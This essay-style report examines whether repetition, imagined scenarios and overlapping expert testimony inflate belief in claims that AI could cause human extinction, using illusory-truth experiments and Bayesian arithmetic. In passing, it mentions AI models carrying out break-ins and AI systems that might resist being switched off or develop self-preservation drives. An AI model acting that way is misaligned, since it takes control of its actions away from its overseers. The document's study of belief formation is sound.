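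These numbers are easier to interpret if one counts only whether people answered "true" or "false". If half of people would otherwise accept a statement, reading a premise that supports it would raise that share to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third. Under this simpler analysis, the third result is also consistent with no effect.

Exposure therefore probably does more than create a feeling of ease, but there is much less evidence for this than for the truth effect itself. The evidence comes from one team using the same 24 pairs, and participants gave their ratings within the same session. Mikell and Powell also suggest that people may have remembered a premise during the final ratings but forgotten that it came from a quiz. They would then be relying on a false memory of having learned something, which could fade or last.

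Answering a poll is much like the final stage of these experiments. The respondent hears a statement, often a familiar one, and judges it on the spot. Any ease left over from earlier encounters can affect the answer, even if the respondent never otherwise thinks about the subject and is giving a non-attitude, an answer made up for the occasion. To test for a belief rather than just a feeling, a pollster could ask about a less familiar implication of the extinction claim, such as whether engineers would always be able to shut down a misbehaving AI system. If exposure produced only a feeling, people who had often heard the extinction claim should agree with it more than others do, but answer the question about engineers much as others do. A difference on both questions would suggest a belief, though an argument could have produced it just as well as repetition.

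### Asking people what influenced them

If asked, people are unlikely to know whether repetition has influenced them, though they have a rough idea that it matters. In the first experiment in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, 130 people imagined a typical study of this effect and predicted the answers. On average, they expected participants to call 58% of the repeated statements true and 47% of the new ones. Across all three experiments, people who first predicted their own answers expected a gap of 4 percentage points between repeated and new statements, while those who first predicted someone else's expected 13.

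In the third experiment, 203 people made predictions and took a real test two days later. The test showed that they had underestimated the effect on others as well as on themselves. The evidence that people underestimate the effect more in themselves than in others is less consistent. The difference between predictions for oneself and for others narrowly missed the planned threshold in each of the first two experiments, and the strongest support for it comes from the pooled analysis, which the researchers had not planned.

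People's predictions of how strongly repetition would affect them had almost no correlation with how strongly it did (0.05). Individual scores were noisy, so a low correlation was likely anyway, but the result gives no reason to trust someone who says they are immune to repetition.

The same paper cites a study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which the experimenters explained to participants that repetition creates an illusion of truth and leads to inaccurate judgments. The warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

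## Whether the effect reaches forecasts of catastrophe

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect used trivia, as Henderson and colleagues note. Unlike trivia, the extinction claim is disputed, frightening and about the future, and some people find it absurd. Any of these differences could weaken or change the effect of repetition.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether repeating the extinction claim makes people more likely to believe it. Such a test would show the claim to a random half of a group, wait, and then ask everyone how true it is. Researchers who study opinion about AI risk have tested arguments and messages instead. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition, but in language models on simulated social media, and their answers can't show how people would respond. For now, the evidence has to come from experiments on other topics.

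### Disputed claims

Psychologists have often assumed that repetition increases belief in opinions as well as in factual claims. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) counted about 55 articles that cite a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues as evidence for this, although that study's result fell just short of statistical significance. They therefore ran three new experiments with a total of 552 participants.

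In the first experiment, 181 Americans read a list of statements and said whether each was worded as a fact or an opinion. One of the opinions was "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s." After playing Tetris for five minutes, they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones from 1 to 7. False factual statements averaged 4.33 if people had seen them before and 3.84 if they were new. For opinions, repetition made no significant difference (3.93 against 3.99). The second experiment added political opinions, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents to violent crime. Repetition made no significant difference to those either (4.18 against 4.14).

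In the third experiment, people sorted the statements by topic, so nothing prompted them to notice which ones were opinions. Repetition raised the ratings of facts, general opinions and political opinions by 0.12 points each. Riesthuis and Woods conclude that recognising a statement as an opinion protects people from the effect. Their results support this fairly well for general opinions, but less well for political opinions, which are more like the extinction claim. The effect on political opinions was 0.04 points in one experiment and 0.12 in the other, and chance could easily explain the difference.

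They also report that repetition backfired for statements that participants had correctly labelled as opinions, which scored 3.78 in the first experiment against 3.99 for new opinions. But the comparison is uneven, because the analysis dropped opinions that participants had mistaken for facts from the repeated statements and couldn't do the same for the new ones, which nobody had labelled. People probably find an opinion more convincing when they mistake it for a fact, so this difference alone could have lowered the average for the repeated opinions.

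How much this protects people from the extinction claim depends on how they read it. Riesthuis and Woods treated words such as "could" and "likely" as signs of an opinion, so "AI could end humanity" would count as one. Readers who think "that's one researcher's view" are doing roughly what participants did in the first two experiments, while readers who notice only that the story is about AI are closer to participants in the third.

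Many people encounter the extinction claim in headlines, where the effect of repetition seems to be smaller. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for headlines, compared with 0.41 for standard statements. They suggest two reasons: researchers who used headlines often didn't choose ones that people were unsure about, and the look of a social media post may make readers wary. Many readers are unsure about headlines on AI and extinction, so only the second reason would clearly apply to those. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions, so repeating "Will AI kill us all?" may raise belief less than repeating a flat assertion. Judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it removes most of the effect for a while, and *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same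 for headlines.

Repetition seems to increase belief even in statements that nobody can verify. For such statements, which include opinions and meaningless sentences, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31, not significantly different from the 0.46 for true statements. But that average comes from only 12 of their 366 effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.49.

Repetition may still affect people who have already taken a side on AI risk. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this on another disputed subject, climate change. They analysed the answers of Americans who accepted climate science, 47 in one experiment and 110 in another. Participants saw claims typical of climate scientists, claims typical of climate sceptics and claims about the weather, each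 for eight seconds. Fifteen minutes later, they rated how true these and some new claims were on a scale from 1 to 6.

Participants believed the scientists' claims more than the sceptics' claims. But a single earlier exposure raised the average rating of the sceptics' claims from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. The second experiment included 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change, and even their average rating of these claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50, the midpoint of the scale.

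These effects are large, perhaps partly because the researchers told participants that they would see trivia statements, which encourages people to take what follows as fact. The researchers also excluded about four in ten respondents, mostly for failing a check against bots, and in the second experiment each person saw only two sceptical claims in advance. It would be unwise to expect newspaper articles to have effects this large.

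Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that conviction protects people from the effect of repetition. Participants could identify which claims came from the sceptics' side, but repetition still made those claims seem truer. If the same holds for AI, someone who fears extinction would find the claim that the risk is hype a little truer after hearing it again. Repeating the extinction claim might have the same effect on someone who dismisses it. However, Jiang and colleagues had too few climate sceptics in their samples to test whether people who reject a scientific warning also respond to its repetition.

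### Imagined futures

A person who reads that AI could wipe out humanity may also picture it happening. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. This resembles processing fluency, but it depends on how easily the event comes to mind rather than how easily the sentence is processed. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau) cites a 1978 study by Carroll among the evidence that people who vividly imagine an event then think it more likely.

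Garcia Jimenez and colleagues tested what happens when people imagine the same event several times. In their first experiment, 32 young adults each chose ten everyday events from a list, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Five fitted their plans for the next month and five did not. They imagined each event three times, for 15 seconds each time, and each time rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen. Their belief did not change for either kind of event.

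In the second experiment, 69 people named five events they were certain would happen in the next month and five they were unsure about. Belief in the certain events stayed the same, but belief in the uncertain ones rose. By the third time, the odds of a higher rating were 75% greater than at the first. For example, a 50% chance of scoring at least 4 would have risen to about 64%.

The researchers conclude that repeated imagining affects belief only when people can't settle the question from knowledge of their own lives. By that reasoning, it could affect belief in AI extinction, since no one can tell from personal experience whether that will happen.

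Another possible explanation is that belief stayed flat in the first experiment because repeatedly imagining the events did not make them feel easier to imagine, and not because people knew better. In the second experiment, repetition did make the events feel easier to imagine, and the gain in belief disappeared when the analysis controlled for that ease. The certain events in the second experiment also became easier to imagine, but belief in them was already so high that it had little room to rise.

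Unlike extinction, personal events are also partly under people's control. A student who imagines a trip to the cinema three times may start to plan one, which is a good reason to think the trip more likely. Imagining a catastrophe gives the student no such reason. This experiment therefore can't show whether repeated imagining would increase belief in a public disaster as much as it increases belief in a personal event.

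If ease of imagining matters, it should make some versions of the extinction claim more believable than others. Films have made killer robots easier to picture than AI systems that improve one another until nobody understands them. Repeated exposure might therefore strengthen belief in a film plot more than belief in the scenarios researchers describe.

### Claims that seem absurd

Some people find the idea of AI wiping out humanity ridiculous, so it matters whether repetition can make a claim more believable to someone who thinks it is obviously false. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, 2018) found that earlier exposure made fake news seem more accurate but had no effect on statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square." They concluded that repetition doesn't help extremely implausible claims, but that a claim needs only a little plausibility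 for repetition to make it seem more accurate.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook suggested a year later that the limit might come from how belief was measured. Repetition might strengthen belief in every claim by the same amount, with people answering "true" once their belief passes some threshold. A shift that raised agreement from 50% to 55%, the earlier estimate for one encounter with a piece of trivia, would then raise it from 2% to just under 3%, which most experiments would miss. Their results fitted this account, since they found an effect for moderately plausible statements and none at either extreme.

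Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a more sensitive test to look for the hidden change. They took the 16 least plausible statements from that study, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs," and showed each of 232 Americans half of them five times. Participants then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. Repetition did increase belief, but by only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and people still thought the statements were false.

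Individual results also varied a good deal around the average. About 53% of participants gave higher ratings to the repeated statements, 28% gave lower ones, and 19% showed no difference, nearly always because they had rated everything as completely false. The researchers report that the 28% scored significantly below zero as a group, but they had selected those people for their negative scores, so the test was almost certain to give that result. Many of them may have responded to repetition no differently from anyone else but given noisy ratings.

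Together these studies suggest that there is no sharp line between claims that repetition can make more believable and claims that it can't. *The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), likewise includes implausible claims among those that people believe more after repetition. But the visible effect on a firm disbeliever is tiny. Someone who finds AI extinction as implausible as a square Earth won't become worried after reading five headlines about it.

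Most of the public is nowhere near that extreme. When 63% of Americans tell a pollster that they fear AI could end humanity, a small shift in belief can change many answers. The word "could" also makes agreement easy, since people who put the chance at 1% and at 30% can both call the claim true. Both would probably consider a forecast that AI *will* end humanity within ten years unlikely. If Fazio and colleagues are right, repetition should therefore have a more visible effect on the vaguer claim.

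Participants in these experiments rated how true a statement was or how strongly they believed it. None gave a probability, so it is unclear from the results whether repetition would raise someone's estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 2%, or leave it at 1% and make them more willing to agree that extinction is possible.

### Belief and alarm

Unlike trivia about elephants, the extinction claim might upset people. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron studied how repetition affects feelings as well as belief. For 15 days, they texted five headlines a day to 607 Americans, who earned a few cents for each reply. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some were true, but the study focused on eight false ones, which the researchers sent at varying frequencies. On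 day 16, participants rated those eight and eight new false headlines on scales from 0 to 100.

Participants judged the repeated headlines to be truer than new ones (51.1 compared with 47.3), but the behaviour in them to be slightly less unethical (79.4 compared with 80.9). They also felt less angry about the behaviour and thought it less unusual. Few had guessed the purpose of the study.

Both effects grew as people saw a headline more times, but each further viewing had a smaller effect. In the researchers' model, each doubling of views raised the truth rating by about one point and lowered the rating of how unethical the behaviour was by about half a point. Someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate it about four points truer than someone seeing it for the first time. A similar experiment with trivia had found an effect nearly three times as large.

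This design is much closer than a laboratory quiz to the way people encounter news about AI. Participants received the messages on their phones over two weeks, while they were busy with other things. They rated each headline for interest, so they were probably more attentive than most people are to a news alert. If the result also holds for forecasts of catastrophe, frequent headlines about AI and extinction would make the claim a little more believable, but could explain only a small part of a strong conviction.

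Some claims about AI risk are also accusations of wrongdoing. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives, which most readers would condemn if they believed him. Readers who encounter that accusation repeatedly might find it slightly more credible and mind it slightly less. The drop in concern was very small, however, and people still cared about the repeated wrongdoings, rating them 79 out of 100.

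The effect of repetition on fear is less clear. Pillai and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the softening in moral judgments to reduced anger, though they acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't establish the cause. Fear for oneself and one's children may fade differently from anger at a company that has hurt someone else.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. Pillai and colleagues note that repetition could make a wrongdoing seem worse by making it more salient, and cite work by Mrkva and Van Boven in which greater exposure made emotional reactions more intense. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* says that familiarity can also make things seem more important, and that most studies of the illusory truth effect don't test whether repetition changes anything besides judged truth.

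A tenth warning about extinction could leave people either more frightened than the first did or less. If it leaves them less frightened, polls that measure concern will understate how much repetition has raised belief. Someone might gradually come to think extinction is quite likely, get used to the idea, and tell a pollster they are only somewhat concerned.

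## When hearing a claim again is evidence

In most experiments on repetition, the researchers choose at random which statements to repeat, so hearing one again is not evidence that it is true. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes repeat a claim because it is true. If five doctors examine a mole separately and all find it worrying, the patient has more reason to worry than if only one doctor had. Some of the belief that follows repetition may therefore be a sensible response to evidence.

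### Adding up reports

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. Someone with a credence of 2% in a claim gives it odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert who looks into a danger will warn of it 60% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises a credence of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, to about 6%, or odds of 3 to 49.

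If five experts reach their views independently and all of them warn of the danger, the listener multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. The odds become 243 to 49, and the credence rises to about 83%. But if four of them only repeat what the first one said, they would have said it whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence stays at 6%.

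Most real cases fall between pure copying and full independence. Suppose each of the four later experts has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judges independently. If the danger is real, each will warn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. If it is not, each will warn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Each later warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, and the five warnings together raise the credence to about 16%, which is much closer to the result for five copies than to the result for five independent reports.

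The listener should also count the experts who looked into the danger and did not warn. On the same figures, an expert stays silent 40% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it is not, so each silence halves the odds that the danger is real.

| What the listener learns | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 3 | 6% |
| One warning and four copies of it | 3 | 6% |
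| Five independent warnings and five independent silences | 7.6 | 13% |
| Five warnings, each later one with a 50% chance of being a copy | 9.5 | 16% |
| Five independent warnings | 243 | 83% |

Experts' opinions can also be dependent without any copying, because the experts rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own judgment with an AI system's when the two share some of their information. Because of this overlap, the second opinion adds less information than an independent one would, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap also counts the shared information twice.

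How much repeated warnings should raise belief depends on the likelihood ratio. If experts would warn 60% of the time when a danger is real and 50% of the time when it is not, each warning has a ratio of only 1.2. Even five independent warnings would then raise a credence of 2% to just under 5%, less than a single warning did in the earlier example. People who call warnings about AI "fear marketing" are in effect arguing that the companies would issue them whether or not the danger was real.

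### A rational model of the illusory truth effect

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue that believing a statement more when it is repeated is a good habit in most places where people get information. In their model, a source makes a series of statements drawn from a stock of possible true and false ones, and its credibility is how strongly it favours the true ones. Repetition should raise belief if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. If it never made mistakes, hearing a statement once would be enough to know it was true.

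In a simplified version, each time the source speaks, it is twice as likely to choose any particular true statement as any particular false one. Each hearing then doubles the odds that a statement is true. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The gains shrink, as they did in Hassan and Barber's experiments. But if the source is half as likely to choose any particular true statement as any particular false one, each hearing halves the odds, and the listener should move from 50% to 33%, then 20%.

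The researchers tested this prediction in an experiment with nearly 5,000 people. Participants saw 16 news headlines and said in three rounds whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group and four for the other. Both groups then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six of these, three true and three false, were repeats from the original 16.

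Repetition raised belief by about 2 points, and the quality of the headlines changed that effect by about 1.5 points. According to *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people in the group shown mostly false headlines showed no effect of repetition, and some believed repeated headlines less. Each person's score is noisy because it is based on six repeated headlines, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than the number of people who showed no effect. In a second experiment, 2,484 people judged statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than how familiar, interesting or plausible the statement was.

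However, Bell and colleagues found that labelling claims as advertising did not reduce the effect of repetition when people simply read them. Perhaps repetition sways people less when they can see for themselves that much of what they are reading is false, as they could with the headlines, but not when a label only gives them reason to be suspicious.

The model's main weakness as a defence of everyday belief is that it assumes the source checks the facts again before each repetition. This holds for a thermometer that sometimes gives a wrong reading, so a second reading is useful. But a person who has made up their mind will probably repeat any error they made the first time, so hearing them again adds almost nothing. It adds a little if they have seen new evidence since then and could have changed their mind. People also repeat claims because the claims attract readers or serve their interests,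 and then the number of repetitions depends on something other than truth.

A listener also has to estimate how credible the source is. Readers can learn whether a newspaper is reliable about elections and football, because they eventually find out who won. They have no such record for its reports on human extinction, so they must judge its credibility by its record on other subjects. The model therefore gives a good reason for a general habit of believing what one often hears, but a much weaker reason for applying that habit to the extinction claim.

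### One voice or many

To use repetition well, people have to keep track of who said what. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) tested whether they do. In the study, 177 students read about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners discussing whether the state should preserve open space, then estimated how many homeowners in the state supported the policy. Students who read one favourable comment from one member gave an average estimate of 57%. The average was 66% for those who read three favourable comments from the same member, and 72% for those who read three from three different members.

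Weaver and colleagues calculate that, across their studies, one person speaking three times had 90% of the influence of three people. They seem to have compared the estimates themselves, such as 66% with 72%, which credits repetition with support that students inferred from a single comment. In this study, repetition raised the estimate from 57% to 66%, while two additional people raised it to 72%. Repetition therefore had about 60% of the effect of two additional people, which is still far more than it should have had.

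Prior knowledge helped only briefly. Princeton students knew that most students there opposed creating professional schools at the university. When they estimated campus opinion immediately, reading three comments from one student in favor of the schools had no more effect than reading one. If they first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article, those who had read three comments estimated more support for the schools than those who had read one. Weaver and colleagues suggest that the opinion still felt familiar after the delay, but the students had forgotten why.

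These studies measured how popular an opinion seemed, whereas Pillai and Fazio measured belief in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. In one of their three experiments, 229 Americans saw true news headlines three times each, next to a photograph of the person sharing them. Some headlines were shared by the same person every time and others by three different people. Average belief, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 3.66 for new headlines, 3.81 for those shared by one person and 3.79 for those shared by three. The number of people made no significant difference, but participants had barely noticed it. On average, they guessed that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 had shared those that came from three.

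Three people sharing a headline are not much better evidence than one, because they may know nothing about it. Additional experts who have studied a question can add more. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, except that all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side.

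On a 100-point scale, people who had read articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident than the third group that the economy would improve. People who had read four articles citing one expert were 13 points more confident. Most could identify the experts afterwards, so they had noticed the repetition and still given it nearly full weight. The experiment can't show which group was wrong. People may have given too much weight to four articles citing one expert, or too little to four experts who agreed.

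The result may also be reasonable, because four journalists who all choose the same expert may know that this expert is especially good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays by students, who can't check what they cite, and found the same pattern. But readers could have assumed that the students chose the most persuasive source.

People did much better when the question was one of simple observation. In another experiment, the articles reported whether students said they had seen a bear at a school. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. Readers evidently understand that quoting a witness again doesn't add another witness. They seem less able to apply this to forecasts and expert judgments, which include the extinction claim.

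Later research has narrowed the finding. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes a study in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tested whether four articles were too few. They showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, which cited either the same expert each time or a different one. Both groups had become about equally confident after the first few posts, but confidence then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the group that saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave the same result.

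So people do notice eventually, at least when ten posts on one subject appear in a row with the expert's name in each. But news about AI arrives over months, mixed with other news. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) models a reader who is more likely to remember having heard from someone the more messages that person sends, and less likely the more messages everyone else sends. When the reader forgets, they count that person's next message as new evidence. If this goes on long enough, they become almost certain of one side or the other, although the number of people speaking has not changed.

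Their experiment suggests that the error is modest over a short period. Participants read comments by eight or ten people about a photograph of a dress that some see as black and blue and others as white and gold. They then estimated how many people saw each combination, and earned more for accurate answers. One person's comment appeared up to six times. When it appeared six times, participants overcounted by about one person on average, and by less if they knew the question in advance.

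Forgetting is only part of the problem. Sassine and colleagues also recount an experiment by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, in which people estimated an unknown quantity from several signals that partly overlapped. People mostly struggled to notice the overlap and see what to do about it, more than with the arithmetic. This fits the study that used articles about Japan's economy, in which people knew that the articles shared a source but did not adjust for it.

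### How independent the warnings about AI are

A reader of AI news has to judge the same kind of overlap, usually with much less information about who relied on whom. The statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in May 2023 is a good place to start because it names its supporters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports hundreds of signatories. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

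There are good reasons to count some of these people separately. They include academics and the heads of rival companies, whose interests differ. Many know the technology well enough to judge it for themselves, and each could have refused to sign.

But they all signed one sentence that one organisation had published, so the identical wording doesn't show that they agreed in detail. Many had probably read the same arguments. Anyone who signed after seeing Hinton's name had a reason to sign that was not new evidence about AI. Economists call it an information cascade when people follow those who went before them in this way, and a long list of names may then rest on the judgment of the first few. According to Richardson (2025), the evidence is mixed on whether people watch out for cascades. The list also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with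 Hinton and Bengio, thinks the risk is close to zero.

The sentence, which pollsters have since asked the public about, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". It gives no probability, so it is better evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously than that they think extinction is likely.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers answer privately and the results include those who are not worried. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

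The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures. At least half answered 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. Quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound more worried than they were, but the median alone doesn't show how worried a large minority was.

Private answers can still share the same errors, since AI researchers study similar material and follow the same public debate. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If every pair of respondents has errors with a correlation of *r* (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), then *n* respondents are worth this many independent ones:

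*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between their errors were only 0.2, the 1,321 researchers would be worth about five researchers with independent errors. Surveying a million more would not help, because the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is five. Nobody knows the true correlation, since measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer. But the formula shows why a large survey can establish what researchers think and still be far from establishing whether they are right.

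Field gives some reason to think the dependence is considerable. The experts in that survey tended to hold one of two sets of linked beliefs. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the risk. Those who expected AI systems to develop drives such as self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. An expert who offers three of these opinions may therefore be expressing one underlying view of what AI is. If researchers who have not studied AI safety base their estimates partly on the news, then a headline about those estimates partly repeats what the news had already told the public.

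The prominent warnings of 2026 come from a smaller group. Jack Clark, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon have all worked at Anthropic. One reason to count their warnings separately is that Clark co-founded the company, while Coxon resigned and denounced it. A shared wish to promote Anthropic would not easily explain both men's warnings. They may also have seen systems and test results that outsiders had not, so the first insider to speak can tell the public something new.

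The second and third employees to make the claim add less evidence than the first, because they have probably seen much the same evidence and discussed it with the same colleagues. A company known for its concern about AI safety also tends to attract people who were already worried. Samuel Marks has remarked that the more senior employees are more concerned. That may be because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to stay and be promoted.

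News coverage then repeats what these people say. A reader who sees Hubinger's estimate in several outlets has received the same report several times. Coxon's posts are one man's testimony, however many people read them. Each of the summer's break-ins by AI models is evidence, but further articles about the same break-in add evidence only if they add facts.

The statement, the survey and the insiders together therefore count as more than one independent report, but far fewer than the number of names attached to them. On the illustrative figures used earlier, one report raises a credence from 2% to 6%, and three independent reports raise it to 36%. The result depends heavily on whether the true count is nearer to one or to three, and hardly at all on whether a reader has seen thirty headlines or three hundred.

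Repeated reassurance needs the same scrutiny as repeated warnings. Suppose someone starts at 50% and hears five people dismiss the risk, each with a likelihood ratio of one third. The person's credence should fall to about 0.4% if the five judged independently, but only to 25% if four of them picked up the phrase "fear marketing" from the first. Commentators who dismiss the risk also read one another, and some of those who reassure the public have money in the industry.

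### What a poor origin shows

Suppose five warnings raise a woman's probability for a claim from 2% to 83%, and she then discovers that four of them were copies of the first. She should remove the four likelihood ratios she wrongly multiplied in, which returns her to the 6% she had reached after the first warning. She has lost most of her reason for believing the claim, but she has learned nothing that counts against it, so she should not go below 6%.

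The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief as false merely because of how someone came to hold it. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because they have heard it repeatedly since childhood. Few could give the astronomical evidence, but their belief is true.

The origin of a belief does count against it when the source is more likely to make the claim if it is false. Examples include a habitual liar and the mostly false headlines in the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues. But showing that a source is like this takes evidence about the source. A film studio would make a film about murderous robots whether or not real AI was dangerous, so the film has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. A viewer who realises that it has influenced them should return to their earlier view.

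The same reasoning applies to a man who dismisses the risk because it reminds him of *The Terminator*, or because everyone he follows online calls it hype. If he realizes this, he loses his reason for being calm, but he hasn't learned that AI is dangerous. He also can't restore his confidence by pointing out that other people got their fear from headlines. Their fear may be worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make the argument that an AI system would resist being switched off any stronger or weaker.

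## Why corrected claims keep their influence

Someone who learns that four of the five warnings they heard were copies of the fifth should become only as confident as one warning justifies. People often don't lower their confidence that far. Information can keep shaping their reasoning even after they have read and remembered that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Several well-known claims about AI, both alarming and reassuring, have turned out to be false or overstated, and they may still influence people who have seen the corrections.

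### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses an invented fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced it in 1988. Johnson and Seifert ran a modified version with 64 University of Michigan students, described in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992). The students read 13 short messages from the investigation. In the fourth, the fire captain suggests that the fire began with a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth, a police investigator reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The students also read about oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

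The investigator then withdraws the report because the closet had been empty. One group read this correction straight after the original report, and another read it near the end. A control group never read about paint or gas in the closet.

Ten minutes later, the students answered questions about the fire. Ten of these required them to go beyond the messages, for example by suggesting what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The averages per student were:

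| Group | Answers that fit careless storage | Mentions of the paint or gas as if present |
|---|---|---|
| Never told of paint or gas | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Corrected immediately | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrected near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Forgetting doesn't explain this, since all the students who read the late correction and 91% of those who read the early one could recall it. A failure to revise conclusions drawn before the correction can't be the whole explanation either, because students who read the correction immediately had almost no time to draw any, and they did no better.

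However, the story makes the correction hard to accept, because burning paint and gas cylinders would produce oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, while burning envelopes and pencils would not. A careful reader might decide that the investigator was right the first time. Some of what psychologists count as continued influence may therefore be reasonable doubt about the correction.

### Why the withdrawn cause survives

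One explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. The correction does not erase the original report, so both remain in memory. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind, but it may not bring back the later message that the closet was empty. A student could recall the correction when asked about corrections and still not think of it when explaining the fumes.

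Another explanation is that people fail to update their mental model, their picture of what happened and why. Without the paint and gas, the explosions are unexplained. People may prefer a complete account that contains an error to one that is correct but incomplete.

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports two relevant experiments. In the first, with 61 students, one group read about paint and gas only as the stock of a shop across the street. Four in five could later say what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.1 answers that fitted the theme of carelessly stored paint and gas. Students who had read that the paint and gas were in the closet averaged 3.9 such answers if nobody corrected the report and 3.4 if the investigator withdrew it. Evidently the idea had to explain something, and not just be remembered, to influence the students' answers.

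In the second experiment, 81 students read a longer version of the story. A plain correction barely reduced the average number of answers that fitted the withdrawn report, from 4.3 with no correction to 4.1. Other students read the same correction and then learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums. They gave only 2.6. Students who had read about the rags but never about paint or gas in the closet gave 2.1, so the alternative explanation removed about three quarters of the excess over that baseline.

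Yet the students who had this alternative still mentioned the paint or gas 3.3 times on average, only slightly less than the 3.7 after a plain correction. Students who had never read about the paint or gas mentioned them 0.3 times. People seem to have mostly updated their mental model but kept remembering the paint or gas anyway, so both explanations may be partly right.

Plain corrections can work better than they did in Michigan. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021) compared four kinds of correction with no correction. A direct correction reduced reliance on the false information by 1.9 points on the study's scale, or by 2.5 points when it included an alternative explanation. A correction that referred only vaguely to the false information also reduced reliance by 2.5 points when it included an alternative explanation, but had no effect without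 one.

The alternative explanation offered by a correction has to account for the event itself rather than for how the error arose. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, tested corrections that attributed the false information either to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake. In their first experiment, they found no evidence that either version worked better than just identifying the information as false.

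### How much survives

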